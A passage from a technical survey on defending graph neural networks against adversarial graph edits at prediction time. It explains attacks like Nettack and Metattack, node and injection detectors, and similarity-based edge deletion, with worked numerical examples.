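# Defending graph neural networks at prediction time: detecting adversarial graphs and distilling robust models

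## What an attacker can change and what can be done at prediction time

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations; in a payment network, they are accounts and transfers. Nodes usually have features, which are numbers that record, for example, which words occur in a paper's abstract. A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation of each node from its own features and those of its neighbours, then uses that representation to predict, for example, a paper's topic or whether an account belongs to a fraudster.

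Using a node's neighbours usually improves predictions, because connected nodes tend to share a class or have similar features (homophily). But it also lets an attacker who cannot alter a node's own data change the prediction for that node by altering the graph around it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of fraudsters who fake connections with high-credit customers to get past a credit-scoring system, and spammers who create fake followers to spread false news further. Such attacks can work even if the model's training data was clean, because they change the graph it receives at prediction time.

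### From a graph to a prediction

GNNs work by message passing. In each round, every node replaces its vector with a combination of that vector and a summary of its neighbours' vectors. After k rounds, the vector reflects information from nodes up to k edges away. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, notes that the summary does not depend on the order of the neighbours and that all nodes share the same update rule. The shared rule lets a model trained on one graph run on another, or on the same graph after someone has edited it.

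The classic attack papers mostly target one model, the graph convolutional network (GCN). Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced it with this layer:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and $\tilde{A} = A + I$ adds a connection from every node to itself. $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees in $\tilde{A}$. Each row of $H^{(l)}$ is one node's vector at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ is the feature matrix $X$. $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

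The layer gives each node a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors. Neighbour $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$ in node $i$'s sum, where $\tilde{d}$ is the degree. Adding an edge to node $i$ therefore adds the new neighbour's vector to the sum and, by raising node $i$'s degree, reduces the weight of every existing neighbour.

Kipf and Welling stack two such layers and apply a softmax, which turns the second layer's output into class probabilities. Their model does node classification, which means predicting a label for each node. The Cora dataset they use has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven topics, and they train on 20 labelled papers per topic. In graph classification, the model pools all node vectors into one and predicts a label for the whole graph, such as a property of a molecule.

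*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways to use a trained model, based on what the training data contained. In transductive use, the nodes to classify are already in the graph during training, and only their labels are missing. In inductive use, the model predicts for nodes or graphs that were absent from training, such as newly opened accounts or a new molecule. Attacks at prediction time matter most for inductive use. Sun and colleagues considered inductive applications common in practice, yet found that the node-classification papers in their survey worked mostly in the transductive setting. Before applying results from this literature to a deployed model, it helps to check which setting the experiment used.

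### One added edge

Take a model small enough to compute by hand. A node's score is the mean of its own feature and its neighbours' features, and a positive score means class A. The node has feature 0.2 and its two neighbours have 0.4 and 0.3:

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3}{3} = 0.3 \quad\text{(class A)}$$

An attacker adds one edge, to a node with feature −1.5:

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 - 1.5}{4} = -0.15 \quad\text{(class B)}$$

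The attack changes neither the model nor the node's own feature. Any new neighbour with a feature below −0.9 would have made the score negative, since the honest values add up to 0.9. More honest neighbours would have made the attack harder. A node with nine neighbours and the same mean of 0.3 has a total of 3.0, so one edge to the −1.5 node only lowers its score to about 0.14. Two such edges bring the score to exactly zero, and the attacker needs three to make it negative.

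### When the attack happens and how large it may be

An evasion attack changes the input graph after training, as in the example. A poisoning attack changes the training graph, before or during training, so that the resulting model is itself damaged. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write both as versions of one search:

$$\max_{\tilde{A}\,\in\,\Phi(A)} \; \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde{A}, X),\, y\big)$$

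The attacker searches the permitted graphs, each with an edited adjacency matrix $\tilde{A}$, for the one on which the model $f$ with weights $\theta$ does worst against the true labels $y$. In evasion, the model is trained on the clean graph and $\theta$ stays fixed. In poisoning, the model is trained on the edited graph, so every candidate edit also changes $\theta$, which makes the search harder.

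The permitted set $\Phi(A)$ encodes the perturbation budget, the largest number or share of edges, features or nodes that the attacker may change. For edges, the condition $\|\tilde{A} - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$ allows at most $\Delta$ edge flips, with a factor of two because an undirected edge fills two entries of the matrix. In their main comparison, Mujkanovic and colleagues allow a global evasion attack to change 5% of all edges, and an attack on a single node to change as many edges as that node has. On Cora, 5% of all edges is about 271 edges. A claim that a model is "robust at 5%" is hard to interpret unless it specifies what the percentage is a share of.

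A targeted attack aims at one node or a few, while a global attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test set. A deployer who watches only overall accuracy will miss a targeted attack, since changing the prediction for one node in Cora moves accuracy by less than 0.04 percentage points.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Jin and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has the model's weights, the training data and the labels. A grey-box attacker lacks the weights but can train a stand-in model on the same labels, and a black-box attacker has neither weights nor training labels and can only query the model. These categories don't specify whether the attacker knows about the defence, which is what defines an adaptive attack.

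### What the attacker can edit

An attacker can edit edges at the target node, edges elsewhere in the graph, or node features, and can also inject new nodes. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, call an attack direct if the attacker edits the target node itself, and an influencer attack if the attacker edits only other nodes. The toy model illustrates the differences.

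| Edit | Access the attacker needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.30 |
| Add an edge from the target to a node at −1.5 | The target's connections | −0.15 |
| Delete the target's edge to the neighbour at 0.4 | The target's connections | 0.25 |
| Change the target's own feature from 0.2 to −0.8 | The target's data | −0.03 |
| Change a neighbour's feature from 0.4 to −0.6 | One neighbour's data | −0.03 |
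| Inject a new node at −1.5 and link it to the target | A new account, and a link the target does not block | −0.15 |

Deleting an edge doesn't help this attacker, because every honest value is positive and the remaining values stay positive after one is removed. Injecting a node has the same effect as adding an edge and may well be the easiest edit in practice, since the attacker can open a new account without access to anyone else's.

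Edges that don't touch the target affect it only after a second round of message passing. If the model averages twice and the three honest nodes have no other edges, the target's clean score is 0.28. Linking the neighbour at 0.4 to the −1.5 node lowers the target's score to 0.08, which is still class A. Linking the other neighbour to the −1.5 node as well lowers it to −0.11. The attacker can therefore change the target's class without adding an edge to the target, but needs a second edge to do so.

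### Four attacks behind much of the evidence

Nettack, from the same paper by Zügner and colleagues, is a targeted attack. It first trains a GCN without the nonlinearity. It then scores every permitted edge flip and feature flip by how far it pushes the target node towards a wrong class, makes the highest-scoring flip, and repeats until the budget runs out. To avoid being noticed, it rejects edge flips that would visibly shift the graph's degree distribution, and adds a feature only if that feature already tends to occur alongside the node's others. A detector that checks only degree statistics is therefore unlikely to catch it.

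On Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, Nettack cut the share of target nodes that a GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1% when the number of changes allowed was the target's degree plus two. When it could edit only five randomly chosen neighbours of the target, 67% were still classified correctly. Both figures come from models retrained on the attacked graph, so they measure poisoning, but Zügner and colleagues found that direct attacks were also highly successful against fixed weights. These results are from 2018 and from small models, but *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes Nettack among the attacks it runs.

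*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, a global poisoning attack. Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, computes how each possible edge flip would change the error after training, makes the most harmful flip, and repeats. With 5% of edges changed, a GCN's error on Cora-ML rose from 16.6% to 24.5%. About four in five of the changes were insertions, and most of those joined nodes of different classes, a pattern that many defences try to exploit.

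A side experiment in the Metattack paper changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML and then swapped weights between the clean and poisoned graphs. Weights from clean training scored 85% on the clean graph and 83% on the poisoned one, while weights from poisoned training scored 52% even on the clean graph. Nearly all the harm therefore comes from training on the poisoned graph. If a prediction-time defence withstands Metattack with a cleanly trained model, that is weak evidence that the defence works, because an undefended model nearly withstands it too.

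Projected gradient descent (PGD) on edges is the natural test for a fixed model. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, replace each yes-or-no edge flip with a number between 0 and 1 and move these numbers along the gradient of the attack loss. After every step, they project the numbers back so that their sum stays within the budget. At the end, they sample 20 candidate graphs using the numbers as probabilities and keep the most damaging one within the budget.

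DICE stands for "disconnect internally, connect externally". Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* as a way for groups to evade community-detection software. Members drop some links among themselves and add some to outsiders. The version in GNN experiments deletes random edges within a class and adds random edges between classes. It uses the true labels but not the model, and it remains a common baseline, for example in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026).

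Xu and colleagues ran DICE, Metattack and PGD against the same kind of fixed GCN, with 5% of edges changed:

| Attack | Error on Cora | Error on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Metattack | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| PGD | 28.0% | 36.0% |

DICE adds less than one point of error, so it is a very weak test of a defence on its own. The Metattack row somewhat understates that attack's strength, because Metattack is designed for models that are retrained. When Xu and colleagues retrained the model, its error under Metattack reached 29.6% on Cora and 39.7% on Citeseer.

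Mujkanovic and colleagues later challenged this ranking. They describe Nettack and Metattack as relatively weak because they choose edits greedily, and they often got stronger poisoning attacks by running PGD on Metattack's gradients. PGD is hard to run on large graphs because it needs one number for every pair of nodes, which is about 3.7 million for Cora and some 500 billion for a graph with a million nodes. The lack of a PGD result on a large graph may thus reflect the resources the attack needs more than the strength of the model.

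### Four things a deployer can do

Suppose the model is in service and the −1.5 edge has just appeared.

The deployer can flag the input using a detector, which scores a node, edge or graph for signs of attack and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. In the example, a neighbour at −1.5 stands out because the other values are between 0.2 and 0.4. Flagging doesn't correct the wrong prediction, so its usefulness depends on how the deployer responds to the alarm.

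Another option is purification, in which the deployer edits the graph before prediction to undo the attack. Deleting the suspicious edge restores the score of 0.3 exactly. But some legitimate edges also join dissimilar nodes, and a rule that deletes them lowers accuracy on clean graphs.

A third option is to leave the graph and model unchanged and smooth the output, for instance by taking a majority vote over predictions on randomly thinned copies of the graph. The result depends on how much each copy is thinned. If each copy keeps one of the three neighbours, the possible scores are 0.3, 0.25 and −0.65, and class A wins two to one. If each copy keeps two of the three, the scores are 0.3, −0.3 and about −0.33, and class B wins. Heavier thinning corrects the prediction for this node, but it also discards more of the genuine information that made the GNN worth using.

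Finally, the deployer can replace the model with a distilled student, a model trained to reproduce the output probabilities (soft labels) of a teacher, here the GNN already in service. A student that used only the node's own feature might score the example node at 0.2, class A, regardless of any edges an attacker added. It would still be vulnerable to an attacker who changed that feature, and it would lose legitimate information from neighbours at prediction time. A student can also keep using edges, but its robustness then has to come from how it is trained, since a faithful copy of a fragile teacher is likely to be fragile too.

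Distillation involves training, but it counts here as a prediction-time defence because it takes the deployed model as given and changes which model makes predictions on the attacked graph. The line is a little arbitrary, because adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked graphs from the start, also ends with a new model. Xu and colleagues used it to cut the error under PGD on Cora from 28.0% to 22.0% with no loss on the clean graph. But adversarial training needs the original labels and a training run built around the attack, whereas distillation can start from the outputs of a model that somebody else trained.

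### What to write down before choosing

Which of the four makes sense depends on facts about the deployment, and most of them are cheap to establish.

The likely attacks depend on who can edit the graph. If users choose their own connections, an attacker is likely to change edges at the target node. Open registration makes injected nodes likely, and hijacked accounts make changed features and edits elsewhere in the graph likely. A threat model should also state how many changes an attacker can make, so that the attack budget is realistic. For example, a platform that limits each account to 20 new links a day can base the budget on that limit, which no benchmark can supply.

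Detection and distillation both depend on whether the deployer has a clean graph they trust. A detector needs clean inputs to set its threshold, and a student needs a graph on which the teacher's outputs are sound. An old snapshot can serve if it predates the attack. Comparing it with the current graph also narrows the search for the attacker's changes. The example node has exactly one edge that was not in yesterday's graph.

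If a vendor supplies the model, or a regulator has approved that particular version, the deployer may be unable to retrain or replace it. Only post-hoc defences then remain, which are added to a trained model without retraining it. Repairing the graph works even when the deployer can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, because the repair happens before the graph goes in. Distillation in its usual form needs the teacher's output probabilities, so it cannot be used with a service that returns only the winning class.

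The time available for each prediction limits which defences are practical. A vote over 100 copies of the graph takes roughly 100 runs of the model, which is acceptable for an overnight job but probably too slow while a customer waits at a till. Comparing a node with its neighbours takes little compute. A student model that ignores edges can be faster than the GNN it replaces, because it doesn't have to look up neighbours.

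After an alarm, a person may review the case, a simpler model may take over, or the system may block the account. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 986 of the 19,717 nodes in Pubmed, another citation dataset, even when nobody is attacking. Automatic blocking carries a further risk, because an attacker who can attach a suspicious edge to someone else's node can get that person blocked without having to fool the classifier.

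## Detecting attacked nodes

A detector may flag a node because it is a victim, whose connections someone edited to make the model misclassify it, or because the attacker injected it into the graph. Most published node detectors find victims, so their alarms are more useful for choosing which cases to review or which predictions to repair than for blocking accounts. *Node Copying for Protection Against Graph Neural Network Topology Attacks* (2020), for example, repairs predictions after an attack but assumes that the deployer already knows which nodes the attacker targeted.

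### Why a flipped node disagrees with its neighbours

In a graph with strong homophily, a node's neighbours mostly share its class, and the model predicts that class for them. An attacker who adds edges from a target node to nodes of another class can flip the target's prediction, but usually affects the predictions for its original neighbours much less. The predictions for the original neighbours then differ from those for both the target and the newly attached nodes.

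To measure the gap between two predictions, the earliest of these detectors uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For class probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. It is about 0.04 for the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and about 1.76 for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

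### A threshold test for one node

Zhang, Khan and Coates (2019), in *Comparing and Detecting Adversarial Attacks for Graph Deep Learning*, turned this into two statistics. If $p_i$ is the model's prediction for node $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, then

$$\text{prox}_1(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} D_{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)$$

$$\text{prox}_2(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|\,(|N(i)|-1)}\sum_{j \in N(i)}\;\sum_{k \in N(i)} D_{KL}(p_j\,\|\,p_k)$$

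Prox₁ is the average divergence between the node and each neighbour. Prox₂ is the average divergence between pairs of neighbours, and it does not use the node's own prediction.

Suppose a target has three neighbours, and the model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for all four nodes. Prox₁ and prox₂ are then both zero. An attacker links the target to three nodes with prediction (0.1, 0.9), and the target's own prediction moves to (0.4, 0.6). Prox₁ rises to 0.53. Prox₂ rises to 1.05, because 18 of the 30 ordered pairs of neighbours now have opposite predictions. The target's prediction lies between those of the two groups, which limits the rise in prox₁ but doesn't affect prox₂. This may be why prox₂ detected attacks better in the experiments.

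To set a threshold for each statistic, Zhang, Khan and Coates fit a normal distribution to its logarithm on unattacked training nodes. They then choose the threshold so that the probability of exceeding it equals the desired false alarm rate. If log prox₂ had a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean nodes, a 5% tail would begin at −0.36, or a prox₂ of about 0.70, and the test would flag the example node. Because the test flags a node if either statistic exceeds its threshold, two 5% thresholds can produce a combined false alarm rate of up to 10%.

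The experiments used Nettack, restricted to edge changes, against a GCN on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs, a network of political blogs. With the false alarm rate below 15%, the detection rates were 79.5%, 88.5% and 77.5%, respectively. The undetected error rate, the share of attacked nodes that the model misclassifies and the detector misses, matters more to a deployer, but Zhang, Khan and Coates don't report it. On Cora, the GCN still classified 16% of the targets correctly after the attack, and the detector missed 20.5% of the targets. If both figures describe the same targets, the undetected error rate on Cora was between 4.5% and 20.5%.

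The test needs only clean nodes and the model's output probabilities, not examples of attacks, so a deployer can add it to a model they cannot retrain. But its accuracy depends on the kind of attack. Under Metattack, the area under the curve (AUC) on Cora was only 0.65 for prox₁ and 0.72 for prox₂. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked node scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

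Zhang, Khan and Coates suspected that their test caught Nettack because the attack preserves the degree distribution of the whole graph but not the pattern around each target node. An attacker could add a local constraint too, and they proposed building attacks with one.

### A test for a set of nodes

A single node's score is noisy, and an attacker may spread small changes over many nodes. *Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs* (Zhang, Regol and colleagues, 2021) therefore pairs a threshold test for single nodes with a test of whether an attacker has corrupted a given subset of nodes. *Detecting Topology Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) later re-tested the method and describes the method's measure of disagreement as the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compute it, we average two predictions, then take the mean of their KL divergences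 from that average. The measure is symmetric and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so one extreme neighbour cannot dominate the score. The two pairs of predictions above have divergences of about 0.01 and 0.37.

The set test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how different two samples are. It needs a kernel $k$, a function that returns a high value for similar items and a low value for dissimilar ones. With $x$ and $x'$ drawn from the clean sample, and $y$ and $y'$ from the suspected one,

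$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

If both samples come from the same distribution, items are as similar across the samples as within them, and the estimate is close to zero. For example, with the kernel $e^{-(a-b)^2}$, two clean nodes with disagreement scores of 0.1 and 0.2 and two suspected nodes with scores of 1.0 and 1.1 give an estimate of 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.89 = 1.09. If the suspected nodes instead score 0.15 and 0.25, the estimate is about zero.

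A common way to decide whether a value is large enough for an alarm is to pool the two samples, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a value at least as large. This method treats the nodes as independent, but nodes that share neighbours are dependent. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) identified three reasons why earlier MMD tests had missed adversarial data: such dependence, a Gaussian kernel that could not represent the differences well, and a failure to tune the test for detection power. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* demonstrated that an attacker can also target the test itself.

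The deployer has to supply the suspected set, such as all accounts that received links from this week's new registrations. An alarm applies to the whole set and doesn't identify which members were attacked. New accounts also differ from old ones when nobody is attacking, which can cause a false alarm, so the clean sample should match the suspected one in age and number of connections.

Zhang, Regol and colleagues also applied their method to a real Bitcoin transaction network to illustrate its potential practical benefit. A payment network is closer to a deployed system than a citation graph is, but evaluating a detector on it is harder because nobody has a complete list of the attacked nodes.

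### Measuring the split among neighbours

DETECTA, proposed by Xu, Yao and colleagues, starts from the same premise but measures disagreement differently. Message passing makes the predictions of connected nodes more similar, which hides some of the disagreement around a victim node. DETECTA therefore replaces each neighbour's smoothed prediction with a weighted sum of predictions made from node features alone. It collects these predictions along short random walks that start at the neighbour and are steered towards the nodes that contribute most to the neighbour's predicted class. Later steps in each walk get less weight.

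DETECTA then measures how far the neighbours spread along the direction in which they differ most (the first principal component). Attacks tend to push a victim towards one wrong class, so the neighbours added by the attacker and the genuine ones should form two groups along that direction. An alternative version uses the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of similarities between neighbours as the score.

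Xu, Yao and colleagues compared both versions with the earlier detectors. These are the AUC values on Cora, in per cent:

| Attack | KL test (2019) | Jensen-Shannon test (2021) | DETECTA, spread | DETECTA, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, direct | 80.8 | 84.9 | 88.9 | 93.9 |
| Nettack, indirect | 64.1 | 64.3 | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| DICE | 64.2 | 67.1 | 72.8 | 74.9 |
| Metattack | 55.2 | 58.8 | 75.2 | 69.9 |

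Against Metattack, the KL test did little better than chance, which is worse than the original paper reported. DETECTA's advantage is largest against this attack, but an AUC of 75% still means that one clean node in four ranks as more suspicious than a typical attacked node.

Much of the similarity version's success may come from roughly counting a node's neighbours rather than measuring their disagreement. In the published formula, each neighbour's vector has non-negative entries that sum to about 2.95, so the squared distance between two vectors cannot exceed 17.4. The kernel is $e^{-0.01 \times \text{squared distance}}$, so every similarity lies between 0.84 and 1. For a node with $n$ neighbours, the largest eigenvalue of the similarity matrix therefore lies between about 0.84$n$ and $n$, which makes the score close to a count of neighbours. The targeted attacks in the experiment could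 change as many edges as the victim had, so an attacker who used every change to add an edge would double the victim's degree. A deployer with an old snapshot of the graph can check for that increase directly, and should compare any more elaborate detector with this check.

DETECTA can be used without knowing the attack or its budget, but it needs either the deployed model or some labels for training a stand-in. By default it ranks nodes without setting an alarm threshold, so the deployer must choose one. In the experiments, the stand-in was trained on the attacked graph, which is a poisoning setting, so the figures may not carry over to a model trained on a clean graph.

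### Learning what particular attacks leave behind

*DeepInsight* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2021) used only the graph's structure, not the model's predictions. It computed 17 attributes for each node. Six describe the node itself, including its degree, how many of its neighbours are connected to each other, and how often it lies on shortest paths between other nodes. The other 11 describe the subgraph within two steps of the node, including the subgraph's density and its share of nodes with only one neighbour. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, was then trained on these attributes to separate attacked nodes from clean ones.

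With all 17 attributes, accuracy against Nettack was 82% on Citeseer, 83% on Cora and Pubmed, and 91% on Polblogs. Against Metattack, it was between 92% and 97% on the three datasets where Zhu and colleagues could run the attack. It was at least 97% on all four datasets against GradArgmax, which chooses edges by their gradient and could delete only two in this experiment. The four most informative attributes did almost as well as all 17.

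These attributes differ between attacks. Nettack raised the target's degree and tended to connect it to nodes with few neighbours. GradArgmax succeeded mostly on targets with few edges. On the citation graphs, it often left them isolated, and a single attribute could expose the attack. The KL statistics are undefined for a node with no neighbours, so an attacker who cuts every edge of a target evades the KL test unless the deployer treats isolation as suspicious.

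A second classifier identified which attack was used, and the random forest did this with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.98 on Citeseer, Cora and Polblogs. Knowing the attack helps a deployer respond, since they might look for added edges after a Nettack alarm and for missing edges after a GradArgmax alarm. But a classifier trained on a fixed list of attacks can only choose from that list, so it would mislabel an unfamiliar attack.

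DeepInsight thus needs far more advance knowledge than the other detectors, because someone must run each expected attack and collect attacked nodes for training. Zhu and colleagues kept only the attacks that fooled the model, so their accuracy figures don't cover failed attempts. There appears to be no published re-test of DeepInsight or DETECTA against attacks from 2025 or 2026.

### Where the premise is weak

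These detectors have little data to work with when a node has few neighbours. If a node has only one neighbour, Prox₂ has no pairs to compare. If a clean node has two neighbours whose predictions differ, its score can reach 1.76, as high as most attacks would produce. An attacker who replaces neighbours is an even bigger problem. Suppose a target of class A has two neighbours. Nettack's budget, the target's degree plus two, allows four changes, so the attacker can delete both edges and add two to nodes of class B. Every neighbour's prediction is now B, and so is the target's. Both KL statistics fall towards zero, and the target looks more normal than many clean nodes.

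DETECTA includes an optional filter that could catch this case. It compares the model's prediction for each node with the prediction it would make without the node's edges, and keeps the nodes with the largest differences. The target's own features would still indicate class A, so the difference would be large. Xu, Yao and colleagues left the filter off by default, although turning it on improved detection of Nettack on Citeseer over a wide range of settings.

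Nodes on the boundary between classes can look attacked when they aren't. For example, a paper that draws equally on two fields might have three neighbours with predictions of (0.9, 0.1), three with (0.1, 0.9), and its own prediction of (0.6, 0.4). Its scores are 0.53 and 1.05, the same as those of the attacked node in the earlier example, so no threshold on these statistics can separate the two nodes.

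In some of these cases, the model may not have made an error. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* used synthetic and real graphs to examine whether the usual attack budgets preserve a node's true class. For most nodes, a large fraction of the permitted graphs changed it. If a paper with two citations gains four from another field, its topic may be uncertain, and a benchmark that still counts the old label as correct will overstate both the harm of the attack and the benefit of detecting it. This matters most for nodes with few edges, because even a small budget can allow more changes than the node has original edges.

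Some graphs lack homophily. In a marketplace where buyers connect only to sellers, every clean node differs in class from all its neighbours. A threshold fitted to those nodes would be very high, and an attacker who linked a buyer to other buyers would lower that buyer's score. The evidence for the KL test and DETECTA comes from citation networks and, for the KL test, political blogs, where linked nodes mostly share a class. Before using either detector, a deployer should plot the scores of clean nodes. If most are already high, the detector will have difficulty separating attacked nodes from clean ones.

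In an indirect (influencer) attack, the target keeps the same neighbours, and their predictions may shift along with the target's, so the predictions can still agree. The KL test, the Jensen-Shannon test and both versions of DETECTA had AUCs between 54.6% and 72.1% against indirect Nettack across four datasets. Indirect attacks also did far less damage than direct ones in the original Nettack experiments, so this weakness matters less than one would judge from the AUCs alone.

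### Detecting injected nodes

When an attacker adds a new node, the deployer can look for the attacker's node as well as the victim. In *Feature-Context Consistency*, Bayram and Cordy (2026) built a detector for the attacker's node that needs no labelled attacks. They assume that a genuine account comes to resemble the accounts it interacts with, whereas a new fraudulent one has no such history. The attacker can choose the new account's features but not those of existing accounts.

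Their model, CB-RBM, extends a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that learns which patterns of features are common and gives them a low "free energy". It receives a node's own features $v$ and its context $c$, the average of its neighbours' features. For features that tend to be opposite in connected nodes, the method reverses the sign of the average, so it can use some relationships that are the reverse of homophily. The score, called the Context Boost, is the amount by which the context lowers the free energy:

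$$\text{CB}(v,c) = \sum_j \Big[\text{softplus}(a_j + \hat{c}_j) - \text{softplus}(a_j)\Big]$$

Here $a_j$ is what the node's own features contribute to hidden unit $j$, $\hat{c}_j$ is what its context contributes, and $\text{softplus}(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$. If a unit has $a_j = 1$, a supporting context of 2 adds 1.74 to the score, a context of 0 adds nothing, and a conflicting context of −1 subtracts 0.62. In one example from an Ethereum network, a typical legitimate node scored 1,046 and an injected node scored 28. CB-RBM flags a node when its score falls below a threshold set to flag 5% of presumed clean nodes.

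Bayram and Cordy tested the detector on about 153,000 Ethereum wallets and 11,000 Reddit users with four types of injection. On Reddit, it detected 97.2% of nodes with fraudulent features and random context, 98.2% of nodes with legitimate features and random context, and 100% of fraudulent nodes linked to a clique of 50 decoys. It detected 88.2% of fraudulent nodes linked to the ten best-connected legitimate users, compared with 52.8% for DOMINANT, an older anomaly detector that also works without labels. On Ethereum, it detected 96.8% of injected nodes linked to well-connected wallets.

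The two random-context tests are easy because the context is random noise drawn separately from the node's features, whereas the context of a real attacker's node would be the average features of actual accounts. The test with links to well-connected users is more informative because its context is partly genuine. When Bayram and Cordy gradually made the context more convincing, detection fell below 50% once the camouflaged share passed 56% on Ethereum and 58% on Reddit.

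The detector also relies on training and calibration accounts that are presumed clean. Bayram and Cordy suggest using accounts with no abuse report after a waiting period, but some fraudulent accounts will still be unreported by then. When up to 10% of the training and calibration accounts were fraudulent, detection of nodes linked to well-connected Ethereum wallets dropped from 96.8% to 39.0%. The false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%, so monitoring it alone would not reveal the drop.

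Recent injection attacks target the signals that such detectors use. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) gives each injected node the victim's features at first and limits how much they can change, which preserves homophily around the victim. *JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) matches the injected nodes to the original graph in both features and structure. None of Bayram and Cordy's four types of injection optimises nodes in this way. In a separate stress test, however, they found that an attacker who can use the detector's gradients can lower detection.

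An attacker can also evade detection without using gradients. The score depends only on $v$ and $c$, so a new node gets exactly the same score as a legitimate account if it copies that account's features and links to decoys that copy the account's neighbours. The decoys would need convincing neighbours of their own to avoid being flagged, which makes the attack harder. How much harder depends on how easily an attacker can open accounts and link them to one another.

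## Detecting adversarial edges and deleting them

A node detector shows which predictions to distrust, but not which of a node's edges caused the problem. Purification deletes those edges before the model runs, so they must be identified first. Nearly all edges in a deployed graph are genuine, so wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them deletes many edges that the model needs.

### Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

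Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, proposed the simplest rule, which is to delete an edge if the two nodes it connects are not similar enough. They based the rule on their finding that existing attacks on a GCN added edges more often than they removed them, and tended to link the target to nodes with different features and labels.

For features that are either present or absent, such as words in an abstract, the measure is the Jaccard index:

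$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

$M_{11}$ is the number of features that nodes $u$ and $v$ both have, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the features that only one of them has. The Jaccard index ignores features that both nodes lack, which matters when the vocabulary is large. Cora's vocabulary has 1,433 words. Two abstracts with 18 of these words each and none in common have the same value in about 97% of their entries, because both lack almost every word, but their Jaccard index is 0. If they shared six words, it would be 6/30, or 0.2.

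In an example from Wu and colleagues, Nettack targeted a Cora-ML node with three edges. The attack removed an edge to a node whose Jaccard index with the target was 0.113 and added edges to two nodes that shared no features with the target. Any threshold between 0 and 0.113 would delete both added edges and would have kept the genuine one.

That gap is narrow, and an attacker who knows the rule can exploit it. Two 18-word abstracts that share a single word have an index of 1/35, or about 0.03. If the rule deletes only pairs with no words in common, the attacker just needs to choose new neighbours that share one word with the target. A higher threshold requires more overlap but deletes more genuine citations. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, make the general point that an attacker can defeat such a rule by building it into the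 attack.

Wu and colleagues report that deleting edges between dissimilar nodes defends against targeted attacks without lowering the GCN's accuracy. But the conference version of their paper, *Adversarial Examples for Graph Data* (2019), assumes that the defender trained the model on the attacked graph, so it tests the defense against poisoning. A deployer with a fixed model can still delete these edges from any graph before prediction, but doesn't get the benefit of training on a cleaned graph.

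If one node has no features, $M_{11}$ is zero and so is the index. A new account with an empty profile would lose every edge, leaving the model with neither features nor neighbours for that account. If both nodes lack features, the index is 0/0 and the deployer has to decide what to do with the edge. When a graph has no node features, a common workaround is to give each node a unique indicator feature, but every pair of nodes then has an index of zero, so the rule would delete every edge. For numeric features, Wu and colleagues suggest a different similarity measure.

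The rule can also fail when homophily is low. In the marketplace of buyers and sellers, it could delete genuine purchases and keep a fake link between two buyers. A deployer can check for this by counting how many edges in a trusted snapshot fall below the proposed threshold.

### Comparing texts with a language model

The Jaccard index counts exact matches, so a profile that mentions films and one that mentions movies look unrelated. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, instead convert each node's text into an embedding, a vector that a language model produces to represent the text's meaning. They delete an edge if the cosine similarity of its two embeddings falls below a threshold:

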